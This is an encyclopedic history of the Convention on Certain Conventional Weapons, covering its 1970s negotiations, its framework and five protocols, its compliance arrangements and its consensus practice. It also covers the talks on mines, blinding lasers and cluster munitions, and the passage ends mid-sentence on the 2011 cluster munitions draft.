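# The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: its founding, its structure and its talks on autonomous weapons

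## How the Convention was negotiated, 1968 to 1980

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts the use of particular weapons in war, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A UN conference in Geneva adopted it on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. The treaty itself is short and contains only general rules. The rules on weapons are in protocols, binding annexes that each state accepts or declines separately. There were three protocols in 1980 and there are now five. The member states, or "parties", decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes without a vote if no state formally objects. In 2013 they took up lethal autonomous weapon systems, the CCW's name for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

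The treaty's full title describes the weapons it covers as "excessively injurious" or as having "indiscriminate effects". Both phrases come from international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought and protects people caught up in them. Sandoz (2010), in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, traces them to a declaration of 1868, in which states meeting at St Petersburg renounced small explosive projectiles. The states agreed in its preamble that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to do this. Two principles follow from this. Armies may direct weapons only at combatants, so a weapon that cannot distinguish them from civilians is unlawful. And to protect soldiers themselves, a weapon must not cause more suffering than it takes to put them out of action.

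Neither principle does much to settle whether a particular bomb or bullet is lawful. Doctors later tried to define "superfluous injury" by measurable signs, such as permanent disability or near-certain death in the field. But Sandoz points out that states never endorsed these criteria and that no authority exists to apply them. A government that wants a particular weapon outlawed therefore needs a treaty that names it.

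For two decades after the Second World War, disagreement over nuclear weapons prevented any such treaty. When states rewrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949, the United States, then the only nuclear power, would not accept a possible ban on using the bomb, while several other governments refused to discuss limits on lesser weapons unless nuclear weapons were discussed too. Governments eventually broke the deadlock by moving nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to separate disarmament talks. They argued mainly that a rule on use alone could not deal with weapons of such strategic importance, because any ban would also have to cover manufacture, possession, transfer and destruction. Those talks produced treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). Humanitarian lawyers continued to work on the remaining weapons, which is why the CCW's title includes the word "conventional".

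The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that prepares much of this law, had already drafted rules in 1957. They covered incendiary and delayed-action weapons and would have required armies to chart their minefields, but governments ignored them.

### From Indochina to Lugano

The American air war in Indochina revived the subject. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) describes the CBU-24, a cluster bomb that opened in the air and released some 640 to 670 bomblets, each with 300 steel balls set in its casing. One bomb could spray up to 200,000 balls over a wide area. Napalm, a burning jelly, drew larger protests because its effects were easy to picture. Landmines and the new high-velocity rifle bullets also caused concern.

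The diplomatic work began in spring 1968, when a UN human rights conference in Tehran asked the General Assembly to commission a study of new limits on the means of warfare. In December the Assembly gave the job to the Secretary-General, whose 1969 report recommended an inquiry into the legality of napalm. Meanwhile, the ICRC was preparing the Additional Protocols, two treaties to supplement the Geneva Conventions (they are not protocols of the CCW). Sweden, where opposition to the Vietnam War was strong, convened its own military and medical experts and then pressed the ICRC to convene an international group. Experts from 19 governments took part, but the United States stayed away. Their 1973 report found that several types of weapon tended to cause excessive suffering or to strike civilians and soldiers alike, but it did not propose any ban.

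Switzerland convened a diplomatic conference in Geneva to negotiate the Additional Protocols. The conference met four times between 1974 and 1977 and set up a committee on conventional weapons. At the opening session in February 1974, Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia submitted a paper calling for bans or restrictions on incendiary weapons, anti-personnel cluster warheads, flechettes (small metal darts), certain small-calibre bullets and anti-personnel mines. According to Mathews (2001), in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the United States, the Soviet Union and the larger members of their alliances either opposed limits on high-technology weapons outright or wanted the matter moved to the UN's disarmament committee.

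Supporters of the proposals had political and military interests as well as humanitarian ones. Mathews notes that the link the proponents drew between advanced technology and cruelty appealed to developing states and guerrilla movements, which had little advanced technology to lose. J. Ashley Roach, a US Navy lawyer who sat on the American delegation, writes in *Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* that proposals their sponsors presented as purely humanitarian also reflected opinions about the Vietnam War and worries about national security.

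Few of the diplomats knew much about wound ballistics, so the ICRC held two meetings of government experts. Delegations from 49 states, this time including the United States, and several liberation movements attended the first, in Lucerne from 24 September to 18 October 1974. One participant observed that some experts described what weapons did to people while others disputed the descriptions. The second meeting, in Lugano in early 1976, concentrated on weapons that governments had proposed, or might propose, to restrict. The two sides' disagreement over fragmentation weapons grew, but support increased for three narrower ideas: a ban on weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, rules for recording minefields and limiting mines scattered from a distance, and a prohibition on incendiary attacks against civilian areas. Borrie traces all three of the CCW's original protocols to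 that meeting.

Jean Pictet, the ICRC's vice-president, defended the narrower course at the end of the Lugano meeting. He preferred "relatively minor results which meet with general agreements" to projects that looked "dazzling on paper" and proved worthless in practice, because rules that armies ignore would damage humanitarian law as a whole. The argument is reasonable, since a ban binds only the states that join it and the states with the most advanced weapons were the ones objecting. But the narrower course meant that the cluster bomb, which had done much to start the campaign, dropped out of serious discussion. Borrie reports that even the Swedes seemed to have lost interest in the cluster bomb proposal by 1976.

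### The vote of 1977 and the call for a new conference

When the diplomatic conference met for the last time, in the spring of 1977, its weapons committee went through the proposals one by one. The UN Secretary-General's *Incendiary and other specific conventional weapons* (1977) describes the results in detail. Agreement on undetectable fragments was unanimous after a brief discussion. Two rival groups of sponsors merged most of their texts on mines and booby-traps, leaving only a few disputed phrases.

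Incendiary weapons, by contrast, were the subject of six competing drafts. Sweden wanted a total ban, arguing that partial restrictions break down under the strain of combat. Australia, Denmark and the Netherlands replied that many states would never accept a ban, and instead proposed a rule to protect towns, villages and columns of refugees. Their draft still allowed incendiary attacks on military targets inside populated areas under certain conditions. Indonesia objected that fire spreads and no army can contain it. One of the sponsors answered that if such targets were wholly off limits, armies would deliberately place them among civilians. Indonesia replied that attackers could use other weapons. The committee could not reconcile these positions.

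Delegates could not agree even on the facts about fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then detonate it. Sweden cited animal experiments to argue that anyone inside the cloud would almost certainly die, often slowly. The American delegation cited tests on monkeys and sheep and said that death was probably quick. It also pointed out that ordinary high explosive was about as lethal and that nobody proposed to ban it.

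With agreement on rules for specific weapons unlikely, Mexico and a group of mostly Latin American states proposed an article creating a standing committee of 31 states, which would consider proposed weapon bans and make recommendations by majority vote. Supporters wanted a permanent link between the general principle against unnecessary suffering and rules on specific weapons. Opponents feared that the committee would apply legal criteria and leave out military and political ones, and France and the Soviet Union announced that they would not consider themselves bound by the article. The conference voted 59 to 32 in favour, with 10 abstentions, but the article failed because 65 per cent of the votes cast was just under the two-thirds required.

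The compromise was a recommendation, adopted by consensus, that governments hold a separate conference by 1979. On 19 December 1977, in resolution 32/152, *Incendiary and other specific conventional weapons* (1977), the UN General Assembly decided to convene the conference with the aim of reaching agreements on specific weapons, "taking into account humanitarian and military considerations". It asked that the work in each case "seek the broadest possible agreement". The mention of military considerations addressed the main complaint against the Mexican committee. The proponents also gained something, because the Assembly put a system of periodic review and the consideration of further proposals on the agenda.

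### The bargain of 1979 and 1980

A preparatory conference met in Geneva in 1978 and again in 1979. The sponsors listed in the United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Conference* (1979) give a fair idea of which proposals could pass. Forty states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, sponsored the draft on undetectable fragments, while three sponsored the draft on fuel-air explosives. Mexico was the only sponsor of proposed bans on flechettes and on anti-personnel fragmentation weapons.

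The conference proper held two sessions, in September 1979 and from 15 September to 10 October 1980. Mathews puts attendance at 82 states for the first and 76 for the second. Most of the bargaining took place in private, which makes Roach's article valuable, though it gives only one delegation's perspective. He writes that the United States had little desire for a weapons agreement but worried that other countries might build broad support for restrictions harmful to its security. It therefore entered the talks as a "holding action" and participated fully to shape the outcome. By his account, the Americans spent most of the 1979 session finding out what others wanted and most of the 1980 session making sure there would be no third session.

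The table compares the proponents' aims, as they stood in the proposals of the 1970s, with the text of 1980.

| Weapon | What the proponents sought | What the conference adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragmentation weapons, including cluster bombs | A ban on a range of anti-personnel types | A ban only on weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect (Protocol I) |
| Anti-personnel mines and booby-traps | A complete ban | Detailed rules on use (Protocol II) |
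| Incendiary weapons | A complete ban | A ban on use against civilians, with limits on attacks on military targets among them (Protocol III) |
| Fuel-air explosives | A ban, except against objects such as minefields | Nothing |
| Small-calibre bullets | Limits on bullets that tumble or break up in the body | Nothing |
| Flechettes | A ban | Nothing |

Even the one outright ban required the military powers to give up very little. It grew out of reports that American bombs had left people with plastic fragments in their wounds that X-rays could not detect. Borrie explains that the protocol did not cover those bombs because plastic fragments were not their main means of wounding. Sandoz calls the protocol one of minor importance because hardly anyone used the weapons it forbids.

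In *The CCW and the history of controlling conventional weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 introduces a history of the talks by the researcher Eric Prokosch and argues that militarised states rejected or weakened humanitarian proposals. The UN's records support this for fuel-air explosives and small-calibre bullets. They support it less well for mines and incendiaries, because middle-sized Western states such as Denmark and the Netherlands had argued for years that only modest rules were achievable and had drafted much of the text on that basis.

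The lack of agreement also determined the treaty's structure. A single treaty on all the disputed weapons would have failed, and one that listed only three would have ended discussion of the rest. Mathews writes that once delegates saw that the text would cover only a few types of weapon, they settled on an "umbrella" treaty, a general agreement with a protocol for each weapon. Later conferences could add more protocols. Mexico had already submitted an outline for a general treaty in 1978. The arrangement suited both camps. Governments that had failed to win limits on fuel-air explosives could raise them again, and governments that wanted no further bans had agreed only to a procedure that could not bind them without their consent.

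Delegates were slow to agree on the umbrella treaty, even though it regulates no weapon itself. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980) shows that a week before the conference ended, they still disagreed about which conflicts the treaty should cover, how parties could amend it, and whether joining should require accepting at least two protocols. Some also wanted the treaty to enter into force only after all five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it, arguing that rules without the great powers would achieve little. Others opposed giving those five any special standing. In the end, any 20 ratifications were enough, and the preamble merely stressed the importance of participation by "militarily significant States". A proposal by several Western European states for a committee of experts to deal with compliance failed. The complete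 draft went to the drafting committee on 9 October, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

### A neglected treaty

The proponents were bitterly disappointed. They had the first treaty on conventional weapons since the 1920s, but they felt that military interests had counted for far more than humanitarian ones. According to Mathews, many developing countries then neglected the treaty because they thought it too weak to be worth ratifying, and a number of military powers did so because they did not want to be bound by even its modest rules. Pictet had based his case for modest rules on general agreement, but the agreement reached at the conference did not lead to ratifications.

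The twentieth ratification came in 1983 and brought the treaty into force that December. Only nine more states joined over the next eight years, so the CCW had 29 parties at the end of 1991, about a third as many as had sent delegates to Geneva in 1979. By then, armies and guerrillas were laying far more anti-personnel mines than in the 1970s, because mines had become cheaper and easier to scatter. Mathews argues that the treaty failed to curb them because too few states had accepted it, many fighters ignored it, and it applied only to wars between states, not because of the wording of Protocol II. The United States, which had taken such care over the text, did not ratify until shortly before the first review conference in 1995.

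## How the framework treaty and its protocols work

The 1980 framework treaty, the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (United Nations, 1980), has eleven articles. They cover which conflicts the rules apply to, how states join and leave, what parties owe one another, and how parties can amend the rules or add to them. The protocols define the weapons and restrict their use.

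The framework does contain a few general duties. Article 2 preserves all other obligations under humanitarian law, and under the preamble, custom and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and soldiers where no treaty applies. A weapon is therefore not lawful merely because no protocol covers it. Article 6 requires parties to teach the rules to their armed forces, in peacetime and in war.

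Article 1 originally limited the treaty to wars between states, military occupations and wars of national liberation, meaning struggles against colonial rule, foreign occupation or racist regimes. Article 7 allows a liberation movement to accept the treaty's obligations by declaration, after which the treaty binds both sides. The declarations in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* show that Israel, Singapore and Türkiye rejected all of this provision and the United States rejected part of it.

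A state joins by depositing its ratification or accession with the UN Secretary-General, and the treaty takes effect for that state six months later. Withdrawing from the Convention or from a single protocol takes a year. If the state is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict or occupation is over and the people protected by humanitarian law have gone home.

### The five protocols

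The party counts in the table are as of 18 March 2025 and come from *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Convention itself had 128 parties then and the same number in May 2026.

| Protocol | Weapon | Main rule | Adopted | In force | Parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Undetectable fragments | No use of weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 | 121 |
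| II (original) | Mines, booby-traps and other devices | Limits on where and how armies may use them | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 | 96 |
| II (amended) | The same | No undetectable anti-personnel mines; others must self-destruct and self-deactivate, or (if not scattered from a distance) lie in fenced, marked and monitored areas; users must clear them after the fighting | 3 May 1996 | 3 December 1998 | 107 |
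| III | Incendiary weapons | No attacks on civilians; no air-delivered attacks on military targets within concentrations of civilians | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 | 117 |
| IV | Blinding lasers | No use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | 111 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | Parties to a conflict must mark and clear unexploded and abandoned munitions in territory they control | 28 November 2003 | 12 November 2006 | 99 |

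Protocol II appears twice because an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A state that accepted only the 1980 version is still bound by that version alone.

Three of the protocols define their weapon by its purpose or main effect. According to the ICRC's 2021 factsheet *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, Protocol I covers weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure by undetectable fragments, and Protocol III covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, such as napalm and flamethrowers. Protocol IV uses the words "specifically designed". A munition that causes the same injury as a side effect usually falls outside the rule. Protocol V applies to munitions left on the ground, from artillery shells to hand grenades, except for the mines and devices that amended Protocol II already covers. It bans no weapon, but it requires armies to record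 the munitions they use and to share that information after the fighting.

### Choosing at least two

Article 4 lets each state choose which protocols to accept, provided that it accepts at least two when it joins. It may add others later. France joined in 1988 but accepted Protocol III only in 2002. The United States joined in 1995 with Protocols I and II and accepted Protocol III in 2009. Article 9, which covers withdrawal, does not repeat the two-protocol minimum.

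Suppose state A has accepted Protocols I and III, state B has accepted Protocols III and IV, and they go to war. Protocol III binds both, so neither may drop incendiary bombs on a military target in the other's towns. Protocol I does not protect B's soldiers, because B did not accept it. Protocol IV does not protect A's soldiers from blinding lasers, because A did not accept it, but B still may not supply such lasers to anyone. The general prohibition on unnecessary suffering still applies to both armies.

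A can gain the protection of Protocol IV without formally joining it. Under Article 7, B must observe the protocol towards A if A accepts and applies it and notifies the Secretary-General. If state C, which has never joined the Convention, then enters the war on A's side, A and B remain bound by Protocol III towards each other. B and C owe each other nothing under the treaty unless C makes a similar declaration.

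In 1980 there were three protocols and each party had to accept at least two, so any two parties would have at least one in common. Protocols adopted since then also count towards the minimum, so two parties may now have none in common. For example, a state with only Protocols I and III and a state with only Protocols II and V would share the framework treaty but no rule on any weapon. Such gaps should be uncommon, since every protocol except the original Protocol II binds more than three-quarters of the parties.

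States can also narrow their obligations under a protocol when they accept it, because the Convention has no article on reservations. When the United States accepted Protocol III, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. Sixteen European governments objected. Germany argued that the reservation would leave a military commander to decide whether the rule applied. The United States explained that it had in mind targets such as biological weapons facilities, where only great heat would destroy the toxins, and Britain said it would not object to a reservation that narrow. None of the objecting governments refused treaty relations with the United States.

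### The extension to civil wars

The limit to international wars was a serious weakness, since most armed conflicts take place within states. Sandoz writes that governments imposed it in 1980 on grounds of national sovereignty, a reason he finds unconvincing. They first removed it for mines, in the amended Protocol II of 1996. At the review conference of December 2001, the United States proposed removing it for the whole Convention. *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Maresca, 2002) reports that no state opposed the idea.

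The new Article 1 covers armed conflicts within a state but excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. It binds "each party to the conflict", which includes rebels as well as the government. To reassure governments, several paragraphs state that the extension does not change the rebels' legal status, does not limit a state's right to restore order by legitimate means and does not justify foreign intervention. States may give protocols adopted after 1 January 2002 a different scope.

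The United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (2001) entered into force on 18 May 2004, but only for states that accept it. By March 2025, 90 of the 128 parties had done so. For the other 38, Protocols I and III in principle still cover only the conflicts listed in 1980, though some governments, including Israel, declared on joining that they would apply the rules in civil wars anyway. The ICRC factsheet is therefore too broad in describing the Convention's rules as applying today in all situations of armed conflict.

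### Compliance

No permanent body checks whether parties obey the rules. Belgium, France, West Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands sponsored a proposal for a committee of experts, according to a United Nations working group report, but it failed to win agreement in 1980. Italy later described the committee's purpose as verifying facts that a party alleged to be violations.

When it signed, China complained that the lack of any supervision or verification weakened the treaty's binding force. In their own signing statements, France reserved the right to propose a remedy at the first review conference, and the United States said it had strongly supported special compliance procedures.

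In 2001 governments tried again to create a compliance mechanism. According to Maresca, the United States wanted compliance meetings and fact-finding missions for the mines protocol, the European Union wanted a similar system for every protocol, and South Africa preferred a lighter one of regular meetings and annual reports. Many states favoured some kind of mechanism, but not all were willing to begin work on one, so no negotiations followed. In 2006 the parties settled for a modest arrangement under which they may call meetings on compliance when necessary and ask a pool of experts for help. Each must also pass laws to prevent and suppress violations, so each government is mainly responsible for enforcing the rules on its own armed forces.

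Inspectors would in any case struggle to verify rules that restrict only how weapons are used. Sandoz argues that because Protocol II permits some uses of mines, factories may go on producing them, and it is very hard to establish afterwards whether an army laid them legally. Criminal law offers another way to enforce two of the protocols, because the statute of the International Criminal Court now lists the use of undetectable fragments and of blinding lasers as war crimes.

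### How the parties add a protocol

Article 8 sets out the procedure for a new protocol:

1. Any party may propose one, at any time, on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The Secretary-General sends the proposal to all parties and asks whether they want a conference.
2. If a majority agrees, and the majority numbers at least 18, the Secretary-General convenes the conference. With 128 parties, that takes 65. The floor of 18 was a demanding condition in 1983, when the treaty had entered into force with 20 ratifications.
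3. All states may attend and participate fully, including those outside the Convention.
4. The conference adopts the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", a phrase that does not mention consensus.
5. The protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it, and only for the states that have consented.

Only parties to the Convention may adopt amendments to the framework, and only parties to a protocol may adopt amendments to that protocol. Other states attend as observers.

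A single party could also request a conference to review the Convention, without majority support, if none had been convened within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. That conference could consider new protocols too. France made such a request in February 1993, prompted by the public outcry over landmines, and the conference that followed produced the ban on blinding lasers.

### The blinding laser protocol

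The idea was by then seven years old. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by an ICRC lawyer involved in the negotiations, begins with a Red Cross conference in 1986, where Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons opposed it, and most of the others thought the subject was science fiction. The conference only appealed for care in developing new weapons.

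The ICRC then held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991. The experts examined the technology, the medical effects and the statistics of battlefield injuries, partly to answer the argument that it is better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, government officials from 22 countries and several scientists disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding soldiers with lasers, but the great majority favoured a specific rule and thought a new CCW protocol was the most sensible form for it.

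The focus on landmines almost kept blinding lasers off the review conference's agenda. Sweden had to press hard before the preparatory documents allowed for new protocols, and the expert group preparing the conference did not discuss lasers until its third meeting, in August 1994. The ICRC wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban that named lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having one.

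Two products changed the debate that year, because governments could no longer assume that blinding lasers were decades away. Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and said it supported negotiations.

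The American policy shaped the wording of the ban. The United States wanted the phrase "specifically designed", which France understood to mean "exclusively designed". On that reading, a laser built to attack both sensors and eyes would have escaped the ban. The ICRC asked the delegates to spell out their meaning, and Article 1 now covers weapons for which blinding is the only combat function or one of several. It protects eyes with or without glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to any state or armed group. Austria won this provision by pointing out that a party might otherwise supply them to a non-party.

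The definition of permanent blindness caused a different problem. It requires an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200, meaning the victim cannot see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. A laser specialist told delegates that this measure suited cataracts but was irrelevant to lasers, which destroy parts of the retina. A few delegations still insisted on a number, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

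The protocol leaves a good deal lawful:

- Armies may use lasers to measure distances, mark targets and attack optical equipment. Blinding someone as an incidental effect of legitimate use is not a violation, but armies must take all feasible precautions to avoid it, including training.
- Lasers designed only to dazzle temporarily fall outside the ban. Doswald-Beck warns that a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.
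- States may still produce and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

The permission to attack optical equipment is the most troubling of these. A laser aimed at binoculars passes through them into the eyes of the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury cannot be called incidental, so the exception cannot cover it, but the text does not settle the point. The text also does not mention civil wars. The delegates agreed that the ban should cover them and meant to copy the relevant clause from the revised mines protocol, but the talks on mines broke down in Vienna before that clause was final.

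The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. According to an ICRC press release in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998), Hungary became the twentieth state to accept it on 30 January 1998. The ban took effect six months later, but it had already had some influence. The Pentagon ordered the army to stop its rifle-mounted laser programme on 5 October 1995, while delegates were still in Vienna, and Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its product by the following year. Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle.

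The 17 CCW parties that had not accepted Protocol IV by March 2025 have no obligations under it. The United States could likewise have let the other states adopt the protocol in 1995 and stayed out. But a state can accept or decline a protocol only after a conference has adopted it, and Doswald-Beck writes that if the conference required consensus, as seemed likely, the few opponents could block adoption. The states that wanted the ban could not then have bound themselves to it within the CCW.

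Governments can decline to join a protocol, but they still have reasons to block one. A widely accepted ban stigmatizes the weapon and may lead to criminal liability of the kind that now exists for blinding lasers. A similar worry brought the United States into the 1979 talks. Any sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, could be blocked in the same way. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of the parties' annual meeting restates a mandate under which the expert group must agree by consensus even on its draft elements.

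## How review conferences and the consensus rule decide what becomes law

Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, but neither of the two protocols added since 1980 came from such a conference. Review conferences and annual meetings of the parties choose which weapons to discuss and how far the discussion may go. The review conference of 1995–96 agreed that review conferences should take place more often, perhaps every five years. The next one, in December 2001, scheduled a shorter meeting for 2002, and the parties have met every year since.

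Experts usually discuss a subject informally first, often at the prompting of the ICRC or a few governments. A review conference or annual meeting then adopts a mandate, which defines what a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) may do. The GGE, which any party may join, works on the subject for a year or more and reports back. If the mandate allows negotiation, the group may draft a protocol, which the parties then adopt or reject. The parties make all these decisions by consensus, so a single reluctant government can keep a subject off the agenda, weaken the mandate, delay the group's report or block the final text.

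The parties bargain mostly over the mandate. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) shows how finely they distinguished between levels of commitment at the second review conference.

| Subject | What the parties authorized in 2001 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosive remnants of war | Experts to discuss remedies and recommend whether to negotiate a binding text | Protocol V in 2003 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Experts to "further explore" the issue | No protocol |
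| Compliance | The chairman to consult governments on options | A modest arrangement in 2006 |
| Small-calibre bullets | Interested states to convene experts, at no cost to the CCW budget | No protocol |

Only the first of these mandates mentioned negotiating a treaty, and only its subject led to one. The wording may not have decided the outcome, because governments willing to accept a treaty had less reason to resist a strong mandate.

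### Where the rule comes from

The consensus rule is older than the Convention. Mathews writes that the weapons committee of the 1974–77 diplomatic conference decided by consensus, although the conference could settle other matters by a two-thirds majority. The 1977 vote on Mexico's proposal for a standing committee fits this account, because the proposal would have created an institution without itself restricting any weapon.

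In 1978 governments began preparing the separate weapons conference but could not agree on how it should make decisions. According to the United Nations (1979) report on the preparatory talks, some wanted the rules of the General Assembly, which allow voting, while others wanted consensus on all matters of substance. The secretariat compiled the rules of other recent conferences for comparison, but the dispute continued. In the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* (1978) for the preparatory talks, the chapter on decision-making contains only the word "Pending". The delegates still had not agreed at a second session in spring 1979, so they deleted the chapter from the rules they recommended for the main conference.

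They also removed references to voting elsewhere. The 1978 rules let a simple majority of delegates overturn a ruling by the president and a two-thirds majority reopen a settled question. In the United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure* (1979), both required a decision of "the Conference", with no indication of how it would reach one. A provision on the president's voting rights became one on the president's participation in decisions. The new rules required a majority of the participating states to be present for any decision but did not specify how many had to agree.

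The conference adopted these rules on its first day. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) mentions no vote on the Convention or its protocols. Consensus became the method because delegates had failed to agree on any other and then never called a vote.

Article 8 requires conferences to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". This could mean by consensus, since that is how the conference adopted the Convention. But the 1979 rules did not require consensus, so the phrase may mean only that a conference must adopt the text under whatever rules it has. The drafting history is little help. The chairman's draft of 25 September 1980, reproduced by the United Nations, already contained the phrase two weeks before the conference adopted the Convention. Delegates bargained over how many parties would be needed to call a conference,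 and one option capped the number at 40. None of the chairman's alternatives dealt with how the conference would adopt a text.

The later review conferences did not settle the question either. When the 2001 conference adopted its rules, the president affirmed in a statement on Rule 34, which concerns decisions, that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". The statement describes past conduct, and it would hardly have been necessary if Rule 34 itself had required consensus. The consensus rule therefore rests mainly on practice. The parties reinforce it through their mandates. In 2001, for example, they required the reports on explosive remnants, anti-vehicle mines and compliance to be "adopted by consensus".

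In principle, the parties could change a practice without amending the treaty. But if a president called a vote, states would object to holding it, and those outvoted could cite Article 8 to argue that any resulting protocol was invalid.

### Consensus without unanimity

Under consensus, a government can let a text it dislikes pass and then put its reservations on the record. In treaty negotiations, it can also decline to ratify the treaty. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN's disarmament office, distinguishes consensus from unanimity, which requires everyone who takes part in a decision to support it.

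In 2018, a UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms adopted its final document unanimously, by 98 votes to none, but not by consensus. One state had objected to adopting it by consensus, and delegates had already voted on two disputed paragraphs about ammunition. The reverse happened in the CCW in 1996, when governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines let a text pass by consensus even though it fell far short of a ban.

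### Mines

In the early 1990s, the UN estimated that up to 120 million mines lay in the ground in 64 countries, and that they killed or badly injured as many as 27,000 people a year. Some later estimates of the number of mines were half as high.

The review that France had requested took 27 months, from the first expert meeting in February 1994 to the final session in May 1996. According to Mathews, about twenty states, later forty, proposed a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Several of the main military powers opposed a ban but would accept stricter rules. A third group of governments favoured a ban but saw that it could not win consensus, so they worked on the stricter rules instead. The conference missed its deadline of 13 October 1995, and delegates met again for a week in January 1996 and for two weeks in April and May before they agreed.

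The amended Protocol II was a real improvement. Besides its rules on civil wars and detectability, it prohibited devices that detonate a mine when someone passes a detector over it. It also restricted transfers, required states to punish violators, and set up annual conferences and national reports. But the ICRC called the result "woefully inadequate". Armies could still use anti-personnel mines, and governments could postpone some technical requirements for up to nine years.

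Canada then invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa in October 1996, and negotiations concluded in Oslo the following September. As Ebo and Prizeman note, the rules in Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus could not be reached. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and the United States, which had no veto, stayed outside the treaty. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and requires states to destroy their stocks.

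By the middle of 2001, 117 states had ratified the Ottawa treaty. The CCW, then twenty years old, had 85 parties, of which 59 had accepted amended Protocol II, on mines. These totals are evidence against the idea that consensus produces wider acceptance, but the membership of the two treaties supports it. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have all stayed out of the Ottawa treaty but accepted amended Protocol II. Mathews concludes that the two treaties complement each other, because the CCW regulates states that are unwilling to give up mines.

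Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Ottawa treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because of the threat they saw from Russia. All five remain bound by amended Protocol II, which is weaker, so they may lay mines again but must follow its rules on detectability, marking and clearance.

### Explosive remnants of war

The talks on explosive remnants of war are the best example of the system working as its designers hoped. The group set up in 2001 met three times in 2002. That December the parties gave it a mandate to negotiate, and in November 2003 they adopted Protocol V. The United States, Russia, China and India have since joined the protocol.

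Agreement was easier because the protocol deals with munitions after the fighting and leaves armies free to choose their weapons. The ICRC's original proposal had gone further. Besides clearance, warnings to civilians and the sharing of technical information, it included, according to Mathews, a ban on attacking military targets among civilians. The ICRC was particularly concerned about cluster bombs, since many of their bomblets fail to explode and then act like mines.

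The protocol kept the first three elements but dropped the restriction on attacks. The 2001 mandate had asked the experts to consider technical improvements, including to bomblets, that would leave fewer duds, but such preventive measures are voluntary in the final text. The parties reached consensus by regulating the consequences of cluster bombs and postponing the question of whether to restrict their use.

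### Cluster munitions

States returned to the subject of cluster munitions at the third review conference in November 2006, a few months after Israel had fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon. Some 25 governments called for an agreement against cluster munitions that cause serious humanitarian harm, but the conference could agree only that experts should further consider how existing law applied to these weapons. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start separate talks.

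Those talks, known as the Oslo process, quickly produced a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of nearly all cluster munitions. In May 2008, 107 states adopted it in Dublin, and governments signed it in Oslo that December. Its parties can decide matters of substance at their meetings by a two-thirds majority, under rules published by UNODA.

Meanwhile, the CCW parties had finally agreed in 2007 to negotiate a proposal of their own. The fourth review conference, in November 2011, considered a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, and could have taken up to twelve years to phase out many of the rest. The United States supported the draft, arguing that it would cover far larger stockpiles than the Oslo treaty because it would bind the countries that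 held them.

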